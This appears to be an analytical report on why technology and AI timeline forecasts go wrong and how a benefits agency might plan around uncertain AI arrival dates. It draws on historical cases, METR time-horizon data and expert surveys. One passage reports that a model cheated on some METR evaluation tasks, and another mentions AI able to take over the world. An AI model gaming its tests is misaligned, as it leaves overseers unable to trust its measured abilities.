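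Averages hide the forecasting errors that hurt planners most. In some of the worst cases, leading experts saw no prospect of a technology that was about to arrive.

In 1901 the US Navy's engineer-in-chief, George Melville, wrote that people were no nearer to a commercial flying machine than they had been ages ago (quoted in Futility Closet's *Unquote*, 2012). The astronomer Simon Newcomb went further and thought he had shown that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted this claim against him after an airman had flown between the two cities. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, Newcomb published one of his articles against flight on October 22, 1903, less than two months before the Wright brothers flew.

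Newcomb's argument was weakest where it relied on what was already "known". He began *Is the Airship Coming?* by saying that the answer depended on making the necessary scientific discoveries. But flight needed a lighter engine more than new science, and petrol engines were improving quickly. The Wrights' engine had about as much power for its weight as a bird's muscles.

Predictions that powered flight was impossible continued to mislead people after the Wrights had flown. *They Wouldn't Believe* describes Americans dismissing reports of the flights partly because famous scientists had explained why such flights were impossible. The US War Department, which had paid for a rival machine that crashed in 1903, turned the Wrights away in 1905 and did not sign a contract with them until 1908.

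Nuclear energy also arrived sooner than some leading physicists expected. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost immediately afterwards. In 1939 Enrico Fermi described a chain reaction as a "remote possibility", but in December 1942 he ran one in Chicago.

People who worry about AI often cite these cases, which Michael Aird re-examined in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020). Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove it wrong, so the forecast helped to bring about its own failure. When colleagues asked Fermi what he meant by "remote", he said 10%, and events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Wilbur Wright is also popularly said to have thought flight was fifty years away only two years before he flew. The evidence is a speech he gave in 1908,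 in which he may have been describing a moment of frustration more than a considered forecast. Because the people retelling these stories were looking for bad forecasts, the stories can't show how often experts get things wrong.

A reader replied that Fermi's 10% still supports the original point, since it shows that one of the best-informed people in the world lacked most of the information needed to predict the chain reaction. That seems right to me about forecasting, but for planning, the reaction of Isidor Rabi, another physicist in the conversation, is more helpful. He objected that 10% isn't remote if it means that people may die of it. The American government eventually acted in that spirit, and in 1942 it was paying for several ways of making bomb material at once, before anyone knew which would work.

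### Fusion and driverless cars

Fusion power is the standard example of a technology that takes longer than predicted. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory finally got more energy out of a fusion reaction (3.15 megajoules) than its lasers had delivered to the fuel (2.05), but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, the international test reactor in France, was originally due to start up in 2016. It is now due to begin research in 2034 and to run on full fusion fuel in 2039. As of late 2026, no power station was selling fusion electricity.

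Fusion has been delayed partly because the physics turned out to be hard and partly because of low funding. A 1976 US government plan gave several possible dates for a demonstration reactor, from 1990 to 2005, depending on the budget. It also described a level of spending so low that fusion would never arrive, and actual budgets later fell below it. The government never provided the budget that any of the dates depended on, so the missed dates do not show that the forecast was wrong.

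Driverless cars are a closer comparison because they are a use of AI. In 2016 Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels working as taxis in 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024, after both had spent billions of dollars.

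Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In 2026 it was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week in a growing number of American cities. But people still could not buy a car that would drive itself everywhere and in all weather. The forecasts of the 2010s were therefore off by a few years or have still not come true, depending on which milestone is used.

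A car that handles 99% of a journey still needs a driver. The remaining situations, such as roadworks or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, are rare and varied, and companies had to deal with them one city at a time. The benefits agency could face the same difficulty, because an AI that handles ordinary cases well may still need a caseworker to spot the unusual ones.

### Solar panels, green hydrogen and carbon capture

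Forecasters have made large errors in both directions about clean energy. Farmer and Lafond report that the price of solar panels, adjusted for inflation, fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, and by about 10% a year from 1980. Official forecasters still kept expecting the fall to slow down. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford collected 2,905 projections from the large models behind climate policy reports. On average, these projected that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none projected a fall of as much as 6% a year. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Many of the models had built-in limits on how cheap solar power could get or how fast it could spread.

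Extending the trend did better, though it was still too cautious. Farmer and Lafond started from a price of 82 cents per watt in 2013 and projected the 10% decline forward, which gives a central forecast of about 27 cents for 2024. By then panels were selling on the world market for roughly 10 cents, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 money. That price was within their formula's 95% range for the year, which ran from about 6 cents to $1.28. A buyer would find such a wide range frustrating, but anyone who used it would have been prepared for the actual price.

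Participants in the 2022 Persuasion Tournament, who badly underestimated AI, overestimated two other climate technologies: green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, and direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the median forecasts for 2024 with the results.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Actual |
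|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Experts were further off than superforecasters on both questions, although they had been closer on AI. They expected more progress than superforecasters did in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

The carbon-capture forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60, but these errors may be less serious than they sound. The industry was tiny and its total depended on a few construction projects, so there was no long trend to extend. Stratos, a single plant in Texas, was designed to capture up to half a million tonnes a year, and its owner had once hoped to start it in 2024. If it had opened on time and run well, the forecasts might have looked reasonable.

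Solar panels and hydrogen plants also improve in different ways. Factories make panels by the million, and each new production line can be designed to make them more cheaply. Hydrogen plants are large engineering projects that need cheap electricity, loans and customers who commit in advance. High interest rates and rising equipment prices hurt these projects in the years after the tournament.

### Why factories waited for electricity

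Electric motors worked well decades before they did much for productivity. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity grew quickly over the following decade.

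A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned long metal shafts under the ceilings. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to be where the shafts could reach them, so owners built factories several storeys high and put the machines that needed the most power closest to the engine. If one part of the system broke, everything connected to it stopped.

Many owners began by swapping the steam engine for an electric motor and leaving the shafts and belts alone. This saved some fuel and changed little else. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, since they could then rearrange the whole factory:

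- Machines could follow the order of the work, so materials travelled shorter distances.
- Buildings could be single-storey and lighter, because the roof no longer held up heavy shafts.
- Overhead cranes could use the space where the belts had been.
- Workers could stop one machine for repairs while the others kept running.

All this required new buildings, engineers who knew how to design them, and electricity cheap enough to buy from a utility. An owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to tear it down. New and fast-growing industries made the change first because they were building factories anyway.

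David was writing about computers, which were then widespread in offices but had little visible effect on productivity statistics. The comparison also applies to the agency. If it gives caseworkers an AI tool that drafts letters but otherwise keeps the same forms, queues and approvals, it is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the belts. To gain more, it might have to let the AI request missing documents on the day an application arrives, and send caseworkers only the disputed cases. That would require changes to job descriptions, appeal procedures and perhaps the law, which better AI would not bring about automatically.

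### A forecast that an industry agreed to meet

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. The prediction held for decades, partly because the semiconductor industry organised itself around it.

No company could make the next generation of chips alone, because each generation needed finer printing machines, purer chemicals and new testing equipment from different suppliers at about the same time. A supplier would have no customers if it was ready two years early and would delay everyone else if it was two years late. From 1992 the American chip industry therefore published a shared roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade. For each future year, it listed how small the features on a chip should be and what every kind of equipment would have to achieve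 to make them. It marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so research groups could see what to work on.

The roadmap's dates were forecasts, but companies also used them to coordinate investment. Suppliers invested because they expected chipmakers to be ready, and chipmakers invested because they expected the same of suppliers. In the mid-1990s, the roadmap forecast a new generation every three years, but competitors trying to get ahead of it soon cut this to about two.

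Despite this arrangement, physical limits eventually reduced the benefits of shrinking components, and rising costs meant that fewer and fewer companies could afford the most advanced factories. The industry published the last edition of the international roadmap in 2016. The roadmap had helped to coordinate progress that was technically possible, whereas fusion's roadmaps did not make it arrive on time.

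### Which comparisons fit AI

| Case | Direction of error | Main cause | What planners did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Sooner than leading experts said | Experts reasoned from existing engines | The War Department turned the Wrights away, then bought from them in 1908 |
| Nuclear chain reaction | Sooner | Key facts were still missing | The US government paid for several methods at once |
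| Fusion power | Later than promised | Hard physics and low budgets | Governments funded research and built other power stations |
| Driverless cars | Later | Rare situations on the road | Ford and General Motors spent billions, then stopped; Waymo expanded city by city |
| Solar power | Cheaper sooner than official projections | Models assumed limits that did not hold | Germany and others guaranteed early solar plants high prices for 20 years |
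| Green hydrogen and direct air capture | Later | Few, large and expensive projects | The EU set a hydrogen target for 2030 that its auditors called unlikely to be met |
| Electric motors in factories | Benefits came decades after the motors | Owners had to redesign buildings and work | Many kept old factories until they wore out |
| Computer chips | Close to forecast for decades | Companies coordinated around shared dates | Suppliers timed their investments to the roadmap |

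AI has something in common with most of these cases, so it would be a mistake to model it on just one. Like solar panels and chips, AI has long records of falling costs and growing computing power. However, it lacks a good unit for what the computing power produces. Solar output is measured in watts, which are the same in any year, but there is no equivalent unit for the ability to do casework. METR's time horizon comes closest, but it mostly covers software tasks.

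Like green hydrogen, AI needs enormous construction projects, and delays in building data centres or supplying their power could slow it down. But software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the gap between capability and deployment should be shorter for AI, at least where customers don't have to reorganise much to use it.

As with the nuclear chain reaction, a small group may also know about an AI breakthrough well before anyone else does. Aird cautions that wartime nuclear research was far more secret than AI research is, so outsiders today should get more warning than the public did before Hiroshima.

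The biggest difference is that AI can do part of the work of improving AI. Computers have long helped engineers design better chips, but technologies such as solar panels cannot help with the research that improves them. If METR is right that AI already accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, past rates of progress are a weaker guide to AI than they were to any technology in the table.

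The right comparison for the agency depends on the decision. Electric motors and driverless cars are better guides for its software contract, because the contract's value depends on reorganising hundreds of people's work. Both suggest allowing extra time after the first impressive demonstration. Forged documents are more like flight, because one applicant with a working tool is enough to create the problem, and this may happen while the agency is still reading expert opinions that the tool is years away.

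## Why forecasts of exact dates go wrong

A forecaster can calculate a precise-looking date for an AI milestone from three numbers, but small changes to those numbers can move the date by years. Most of the causes of error described below make one of the numbers wrong or hard to agree on.

### A date from three numbers

The calculation needs the current time horizon (*H*), the horizon at which the forecaster will say the milestone has arrived (*T*), and the time the horizon takes to double (*d*):

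months until arrival = *d* × log₂(*T* / *H*)

In May 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured at an 80% success rate was about 3 hours. Reaching a work-month of 167 hours from there takes 5.8 doublings, and reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours takes 9.4. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, but recently it has doubled about every four.

| Assumption about doublings | Work-month | Work-year |
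|---|---|---|
| Every 7 months | 41 months (October 2029) | 66 months (November 2031) |
| Every 4 months | 23 months (April 2028) | 38 months (July 2029) |
| 4 months at first, each 10% shorter than the last | 18 months (November 2027) | 25 months (June 2028) |
| 4 months at first, each 10% longer than the last | 30 months (November 2028) | 58 months (March 2031) |

These dates span four years, although they all start from the same measurement. An error in that measurement would matter less than an error in the doubling time, which would change the length of the whole wait. If the true horizon in May was 6 hours, for example, each date in the first two rows would move by one doubling time, which is seven months in one row and four in the other.

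If each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete takes 10% less time than the last, an endless series of doublings takes only 40 months. Taken literally, that means AI could complete tasks of any length by September 2029. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that people strongly disagree about how much of this acceleration to expect, so their predictions can differ vastly.

Estimates since May still disagree. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon should have reached about 6 hours by September. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two estimates for around that time. One converts AI scores on a broad index of benchmarks into METR's units and gives 26.7 hours. The other, based on OpenAI's data about its own research work, is 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. At that doubling rate, the longer estimate puts the work-month milestone in July 2027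 and the shorter one in late 2029.

The conversion that gives 26.7 hours probably exaggerates, because getting there from 3 hours would have taken more than three doublings in under four months. The 12-minute figure may be too low, because some tasks in a company's records may be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of them are, no AI can reach an 80% success rate. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. So OpenAI's horizon is a few hours at roughly even odds of success, but only minutes at 80%.

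*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder set of tests that METR released in November, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that AI remains weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding.

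### Milestones with no clear finish line

Forecasters often have to guess the threshold. The AI Futures Project's original model required an estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would have. Lifland and colleagues admit that nobody knows what that horizon is, and that there may be no finite horizon that would be enough. In the table above, changing the threshold from a work-month to a work-year adds 14 months at the faster steady pace and 25 months at the slower one.

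Vague milestones mostly make forecasts disagree, because people have different events in mind. Making a milestone precise can lead to earlier dates. Forecasting sites have to define "AGI" in terms a judge can check, and Sarma and colleagues argue that the resulting narrower target is easier to reach. This may partly explain why the median date on Metaculus was about 2033 in early 2026, well before the dates in surveys that used broader definitions.

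Better definitions can mostly solve the problem when a milestone is narrow. The benefits agency wants AI to handle an ordinary case "as well as an experienced caseworker". That could mean that AI makes the right decision as often as the caseworker does, or that applicants win no more appeals against its decisions than against the caseworker's. AI might pass one of these tests years before the other, but the agency can choose one and write it down.

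AGI is harder to define this way because AI's abilities are uneven. Sarma and colleagues point out that an AI that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

### How researchers ask the question

Even when survey questions are carefully worded, a change in wording can produce very different dates. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, asking about "all occupations" instead of "every task" moved the median date from 2047 to 2116. Respondents may have pictured tests when asked about tasks, and surgeons or shop assistants when asked about occupations.

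Asking for a year instead of a probability also changes the answer. The survey's organisers asked half the respondents when there would be a 50% chance that AI could do every task, and the median answer was in 20 years. They asked the other half how likely this was within 10, 20 and 40 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that this group's median answer was only 30% for 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years, twice as long as the first group's estimate.

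Forecast dates are therefore earlier when the question asks for years and later when it asks about occupations. Organisers can ask in several ways and publish all the answers, as these organisers did, so that readers can see how much the wording matters. Readers still won't know which answer to believe.

### How analysts combine the answers

Survey analysts have to combine hundreds or thousands of answers into one forecast. The 2023 survey did this by averaging the probabilities that respondents gave for each year. Suppose one expert is certain that AI will reach a milestone before 2040, and another is certain that it won't before 2100. Averaging their answers gives a 50% chance by 2050, which neither expert believes.

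Some of the real answers were almost this divided. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities for automating all occupations by 2080 and by 2100, they formed one large cluster near zero and another near certainty.

Adamczewski also tried combining the answers about tasks and occupations and using the median probability for each year instead of the average.

| Chance of arrival | Published forecast, tasks only | Adamczewski's combined forecast |
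|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2048 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2073 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2103 |

Both columns come from the same survey, and much of the difference in the median date comes from including occupations. Using the median probability instead of the average tends to make early arrival look less likely and arrival by the later dates more likely, which narrows the range. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and no calculation can settle which is right.

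Adamczewski is confident that analysts should show how much the experts disagree. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. A planner who sees only the median date would miss this disagreement. News coverage is also biased toward early dates. Adamczewski found that it reported the forecast for tasks far more widely than the later one for occupations.

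### Tests that become too easy

Benchmarks stop measuring progress when AI gets nearly everything right. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, the exam benchmark on which forecasters had underestimated progress. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, close to the 90% expected of human experts. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so the test barely distinguishes them. A forecaster who mistakes these similar scores for a slowdown will predict dates that are too late.

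Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite METR was using in mid-2026 take people 16 hours or more, and METR warned in May that measurements above that length were unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. If the task length doubles every four months, starting a forecast from one end of that interval instead of the other moves the predicted arrival date by more than a year.

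Cheating makes the measurements even less certain. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

Other weaknesses in tests can make forecast dates too early. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AIs and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measures the pace of progress on the shorter tasks may expect the same pace on the longer ones.

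Better tests help, but they are slow and expensive to make. METR times most of its tasks by paying skilled people to do them, so timing a month-long task this way would mean paying someone for a month. Its February progress report, METR (2026), said that a task suite enlarged in January was already nearly saturated.

### Trends that change speed

A trend can also change after a forecaster has measured it. By August 2025, METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025).

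Cotra, who works at METR, underestimated this speed-up despite allowing for it. In January 2026, the long-run trend pointed to a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later, after the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, that forecast already looked much too low.

Forecasters who expect a sudden change can also be wrong. In early 2025 there were reasonable arguments that AI companies' heavy investment in reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts, might produce an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

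Forecast dates are too late when progress speeds up unexpectedly and too early when it slows down. Some of the recent acceleration may be temporary, because reinforcement learning started as a small share of companies' computing budgets and that share can't keep growing forever. Forecasters can notice a change sooner by measuring more often, but one unusually good model could be either the start of a new trend or a lucky result. If they wait for several models to confirm the change, they may lose much of the warning time.

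### AI that helps to build better AI

AI could also change the speed of AI progress. If it writes code and runs experiments for AI researchers, they may finish the next model sooner, and that model may help them even more. The rows with shrinking doubling times in the first table show a simple version of this.

Predictions about this feedback depend heavily on how much AI helps now, and estimates vary widely. Lifland and colleagues describe a simple model in which the extra speed that AI gives software engineers doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder arrives when engineers work 20 times as fast as they would without AI. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that they already worked twice as fast. On that estimate, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

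The same model gives very different dates with other estimates of the current speed-up. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees reported working four times as fast with AI, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. A METR study found a speed-up as low as 1.04 times, which would delay it until spring 2030.

METR thinks its own estimate is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. The employees' estimate may be too high, because people can overestimate how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster.

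Faster coding does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount, because researchers also need computing power for experiments and good ideas about what to try. According to Newsroom America, METR tested AI in November on designing new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. However, METR's study of Anthropic found no bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

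Even people who accept METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed can get different dates from it. In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to predict when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, and their central dates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028.

A forecast that ignores this feedback will probably give a date that is too late, and one that relies on enthusiastic employees could give a date that is too early. More information from inside AI companies would help, but the companies have commercial reasons to keep it secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other AI developers.

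### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts can change when AI capabilities arrive, because people act on them. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company that announces such goals can hire staff and assign computing power to meet them, much as chipmakers organised their work around a shared roadmap. Optimistic forecasts can also attract investors, whose money speeds up the research.

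Alarming forecasts may delay the events they predict. When Lifland and colleagues published their early dates in November, they also called for AI companies to pause or slow development. If companies follow that advice, the milestones will arrive later than forecast, partly because people took the forecast seriously.

Better forecasting can't remove this effect, but forecasters can state their assumptions. Lifland and colleagues, for example, say that their dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. A planner then has to judge separately how likely a slowdown is.

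### Forecasters with something to gain

AI companies need to attract investors, customers and staff, so they have reasons to predict rapid progress and to describe their results generously. Their leaders have tended to predict advances slightly too early.

OpenAI set its own research-intern goal, and in September its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met it, according to its own measurements. OpenAI defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, its agents were finishing fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Both can be true because the definition allows human direction and sets no minimum success rate. But a customer who heard only the announcement could easily expect too much.

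Commercial interests can also affect the tests that forecasters rely on. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues note that the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its results for o3. This does not prove that OpenAI misused its access, but it gave outsiders less reason to trust the score.

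Independent testing and disclosure of funding can reduce the bias toward early dates, but they are less effective against shared assumptions. People who forecast AI and people who build it often know one another and read the same work, so several forecasts that agree may all contain the same mistake.

### No past cases to learn from

Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right and can adjust their methods. Nobody can test methods for predicting AGI's arrival this way, because its first arrival is a single event that has not happened yet.

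A forecasting model can stay influential even when its main assumptions are very uncertain, because there are no results to check it against. In 2020, Cotra published a model that estimated when AI developers would have enough computing power to match the human brain, with a median date of around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that later versions with updated trends gave central dates around 2030, and that modest changes to the assumptions about the brain can move the date by decades. They also found that outside researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce this model or a similar influential one.

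The main effect of having no past cases is that forecasts can stay far apart, since forecasters have no results that would show them a method is bad and make them abandon it. Better forecasting can't fix this for AGI before it arrives. It can for smaller milestones, such as next year's test scores, but predicting those well is only weak evidence that a method works for larger ones.

### What forecasts can still tell a planner

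Defenders of AI forecasting can reply that it has improved and that forecasts still contain useful information. Forecasters now define many questions precisely and publish probabilities that others can grade, which few did in the 1960s. Some forecasts of AI test results a year ahead have been very accurate.

Trends in time horizons are also more reliable than the individual measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but an error of that size moves the arrival date by only five to eight months in the calculation at the start of this section. If people agree on a threshold and the trend continues, they can predict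 results on software tasks like METR's fairly well.

Sarma and colleagues rank six kinds of evidence about AI timelines by how robust they are.

| Evidence | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | More computing power does not guarantee more capable AI |
| Investment in AI | High | Investors can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier across different methods | High | Definitions vary, and forecasters may be biased |
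| AI improving predictably with more computing power and data | Medium | The pattern may break if training methods change |
| Predictions of specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions matter a lot |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Experts disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurately it predicts dates. Even so, the high rating for investment seems generous. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies with the highest spending often make the boldest predictions, and may be spending partly for fear of falling behind competitors.

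Agreement between forecasting methods can be weaker evidence than it seems. In August, Lifland and colleagues found that three ways of predicting when the Automated Coder would arrive gave similar dates, which they considered somewhat encouraging. But the same people had chosen the assumptions for all three, and within three months new evidence led them to predict much earlier dates.

The ranking still supports the defenders' main point, because the evidence that AI is advancing quickly is much stronger than the evidence for any particular date. The benefits agency can reasonably expect AI to be much better at paperwork before its five-year software contract ends, but it has no good basis for telling its finance office that AI will be ready to handle ordinary cases in, say, 2029.

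## Turning forecasts into a range of dates to plan for

The agency's finance office can budget for uncertain timing if it has a range of dates and a rough probability for each part of the range. Published forecasts contain enough information to build such a range, although forecasters disagree about how wide it should be.

### The case for a wide range

In Forethought's essay, Ord argues that nearly everyone should have "broad timelines", meaning a very wide range of dates. He forecasts when AI will be doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress and be able to take over the world if it had the wrong goals. As of early 2026, his median date is 2038, his 80% range runs from about 2029 to 2126, and he sees about a one in five chance of arrival within five years.

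Ord argues for a wide range of dates partly because experts disagree. In January 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, who co-founded Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 2045 for AI that can do all remote work. Anyone who chooses a narrow range around one of these dates has to believe that equally well-informed people who favor the other are almost certainly wrong.

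Experts' own ranges are also wide. Every leading estimate that Epoch AI summarised in 2023 had an 80% range at least 50 years long. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, spread his early-2026 forecast over several US presidential terms. Ord points out that a planner who acted only on the most likely term would have no protection if AI came sooner and would waste the extra time if it came later.

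A wide range of dates can also give people an excuse to pick the one they like, and Ord expects some government ministers to do this. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because they may not agree until the AI has arrived.

### The case for 2027

Disagreement among forecasters is a weaker reason to plan for a wide range of dates if some of them have newer evidence. Ord wrote before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues think this evidence points to 2027.

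They estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, even without further acceleration from automation. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extending its employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028.

These calculations rely heavily on evidence from one company. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from its published assessment had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies.

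The speed-ups that employees report also look doubtful on economic grounds. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which probably understates AI's total effect because it leaves out any speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself.

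Tadepalli's other objection, which matters more to most planners, is that evidence of AI speeding up AI research does not show that AI will soon master fields where data is harder to collect.

The forecasts are still very far apart:

| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
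| Ord, early 2026 | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the pace of progress | 50% by 2038 |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on most tasks in every desk-based occupation | Roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 |

The experts gave a 20% chance that most panellists won't agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the panel's figures account for this. Otherwise, the figures would be a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050.

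A planner doesn't have to decide who is right. Even the November forecast leaves a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert AI arrives in 2028 or later, so someone who fully accepts it still needs a plan for late arrival. The forecast may also change, since in August Lifland and colleagues felt "somewhat more confident" in dates they replaced three months later.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He sensibly considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it assumes that date and has no fallback. New evidence such as METR's should shift probability towards early dates without ruling out late ones.

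### Writing the milestone as a test

Most organisations can avoid much of this argument by forecasting a narrower capability than AGI. The agency chooses appeals, in which an applicant disputes a refusal and a caseworker drafts a written decision. Its milestone is AI that drafts these decisions to the agency's own standard.

Kinniment and colleagues warned in November that AI's abilities are getting harder to measure, which is a good reason for the agency to write its own test. AI may also have seen the answers to public tests during training. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from the MMLU benchmark 57% of the time. The agency's closed case files are safer, provided it keeps them private.

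In the agency's test (all details are invented), AI and experienced caseworkers draft decisions for the same 200 closed appeals. Senior reviewers, who don't know who wrote each draft, say whether they would sign it. The AI passes if the reviewers would sign at least as many of its drafts as the caseworkers' drafts, serious legal errors are no more common in its drafts, and each of its drafts costs less.

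Even this test is imprecise. If reviewers would sign about 90% of drafts from each, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to six percentage points. The agency should decide beforehand how large a gap it will accept, or include more appeals in the test.

It should also run the test before collecting any forecasts, because AI might already pass. In this example, it doesn't.

### Translating other people's forecasts

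The agency next needs forecasts made with different methods, because each method tends to fail in its own way. Sarma and colleagues describe a possible bias in expert predictions towards dates 15 to 25 years away, no matter when the experts are asked. Prediction markets have trouble with distant dates because bettors have to wait decades for their money. Several forecasts by people who share assumptions should count as little more than one.

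Very few published forecasts will be about appeals, so the agency has to estimate its dates from forecasts about other tasks. It can start with one milestone that is easier than deciding appeals and one that is harder. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AI an even chance of completing eight-hour software tasks at an 80% success rate by 2030, and superforecasters said 2028. If an appeal decision takes a caseworker a day, the two kinds of work are about the same length, but software tasks are tidier, so AI will probably be able to do them first.

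Those dates already look late. If the three-hour figure METR measured in May kept doubling every four to seven months, it would reach eight hours between October 2026 and early 2027.

The panel's AGI milestone is harder to reach than the agency's because it covers every desk-based occupation, so AI will probably be able to draft appeals before it reaches the panel's milestone. This isn't certain, because AI could meet the panel's definition while failing at up to 10% of the tasks in each occupation, and drafting appeals could be one of them. Forecasts of automated AI research are the least useful here, for the reason Tadepalli gives.

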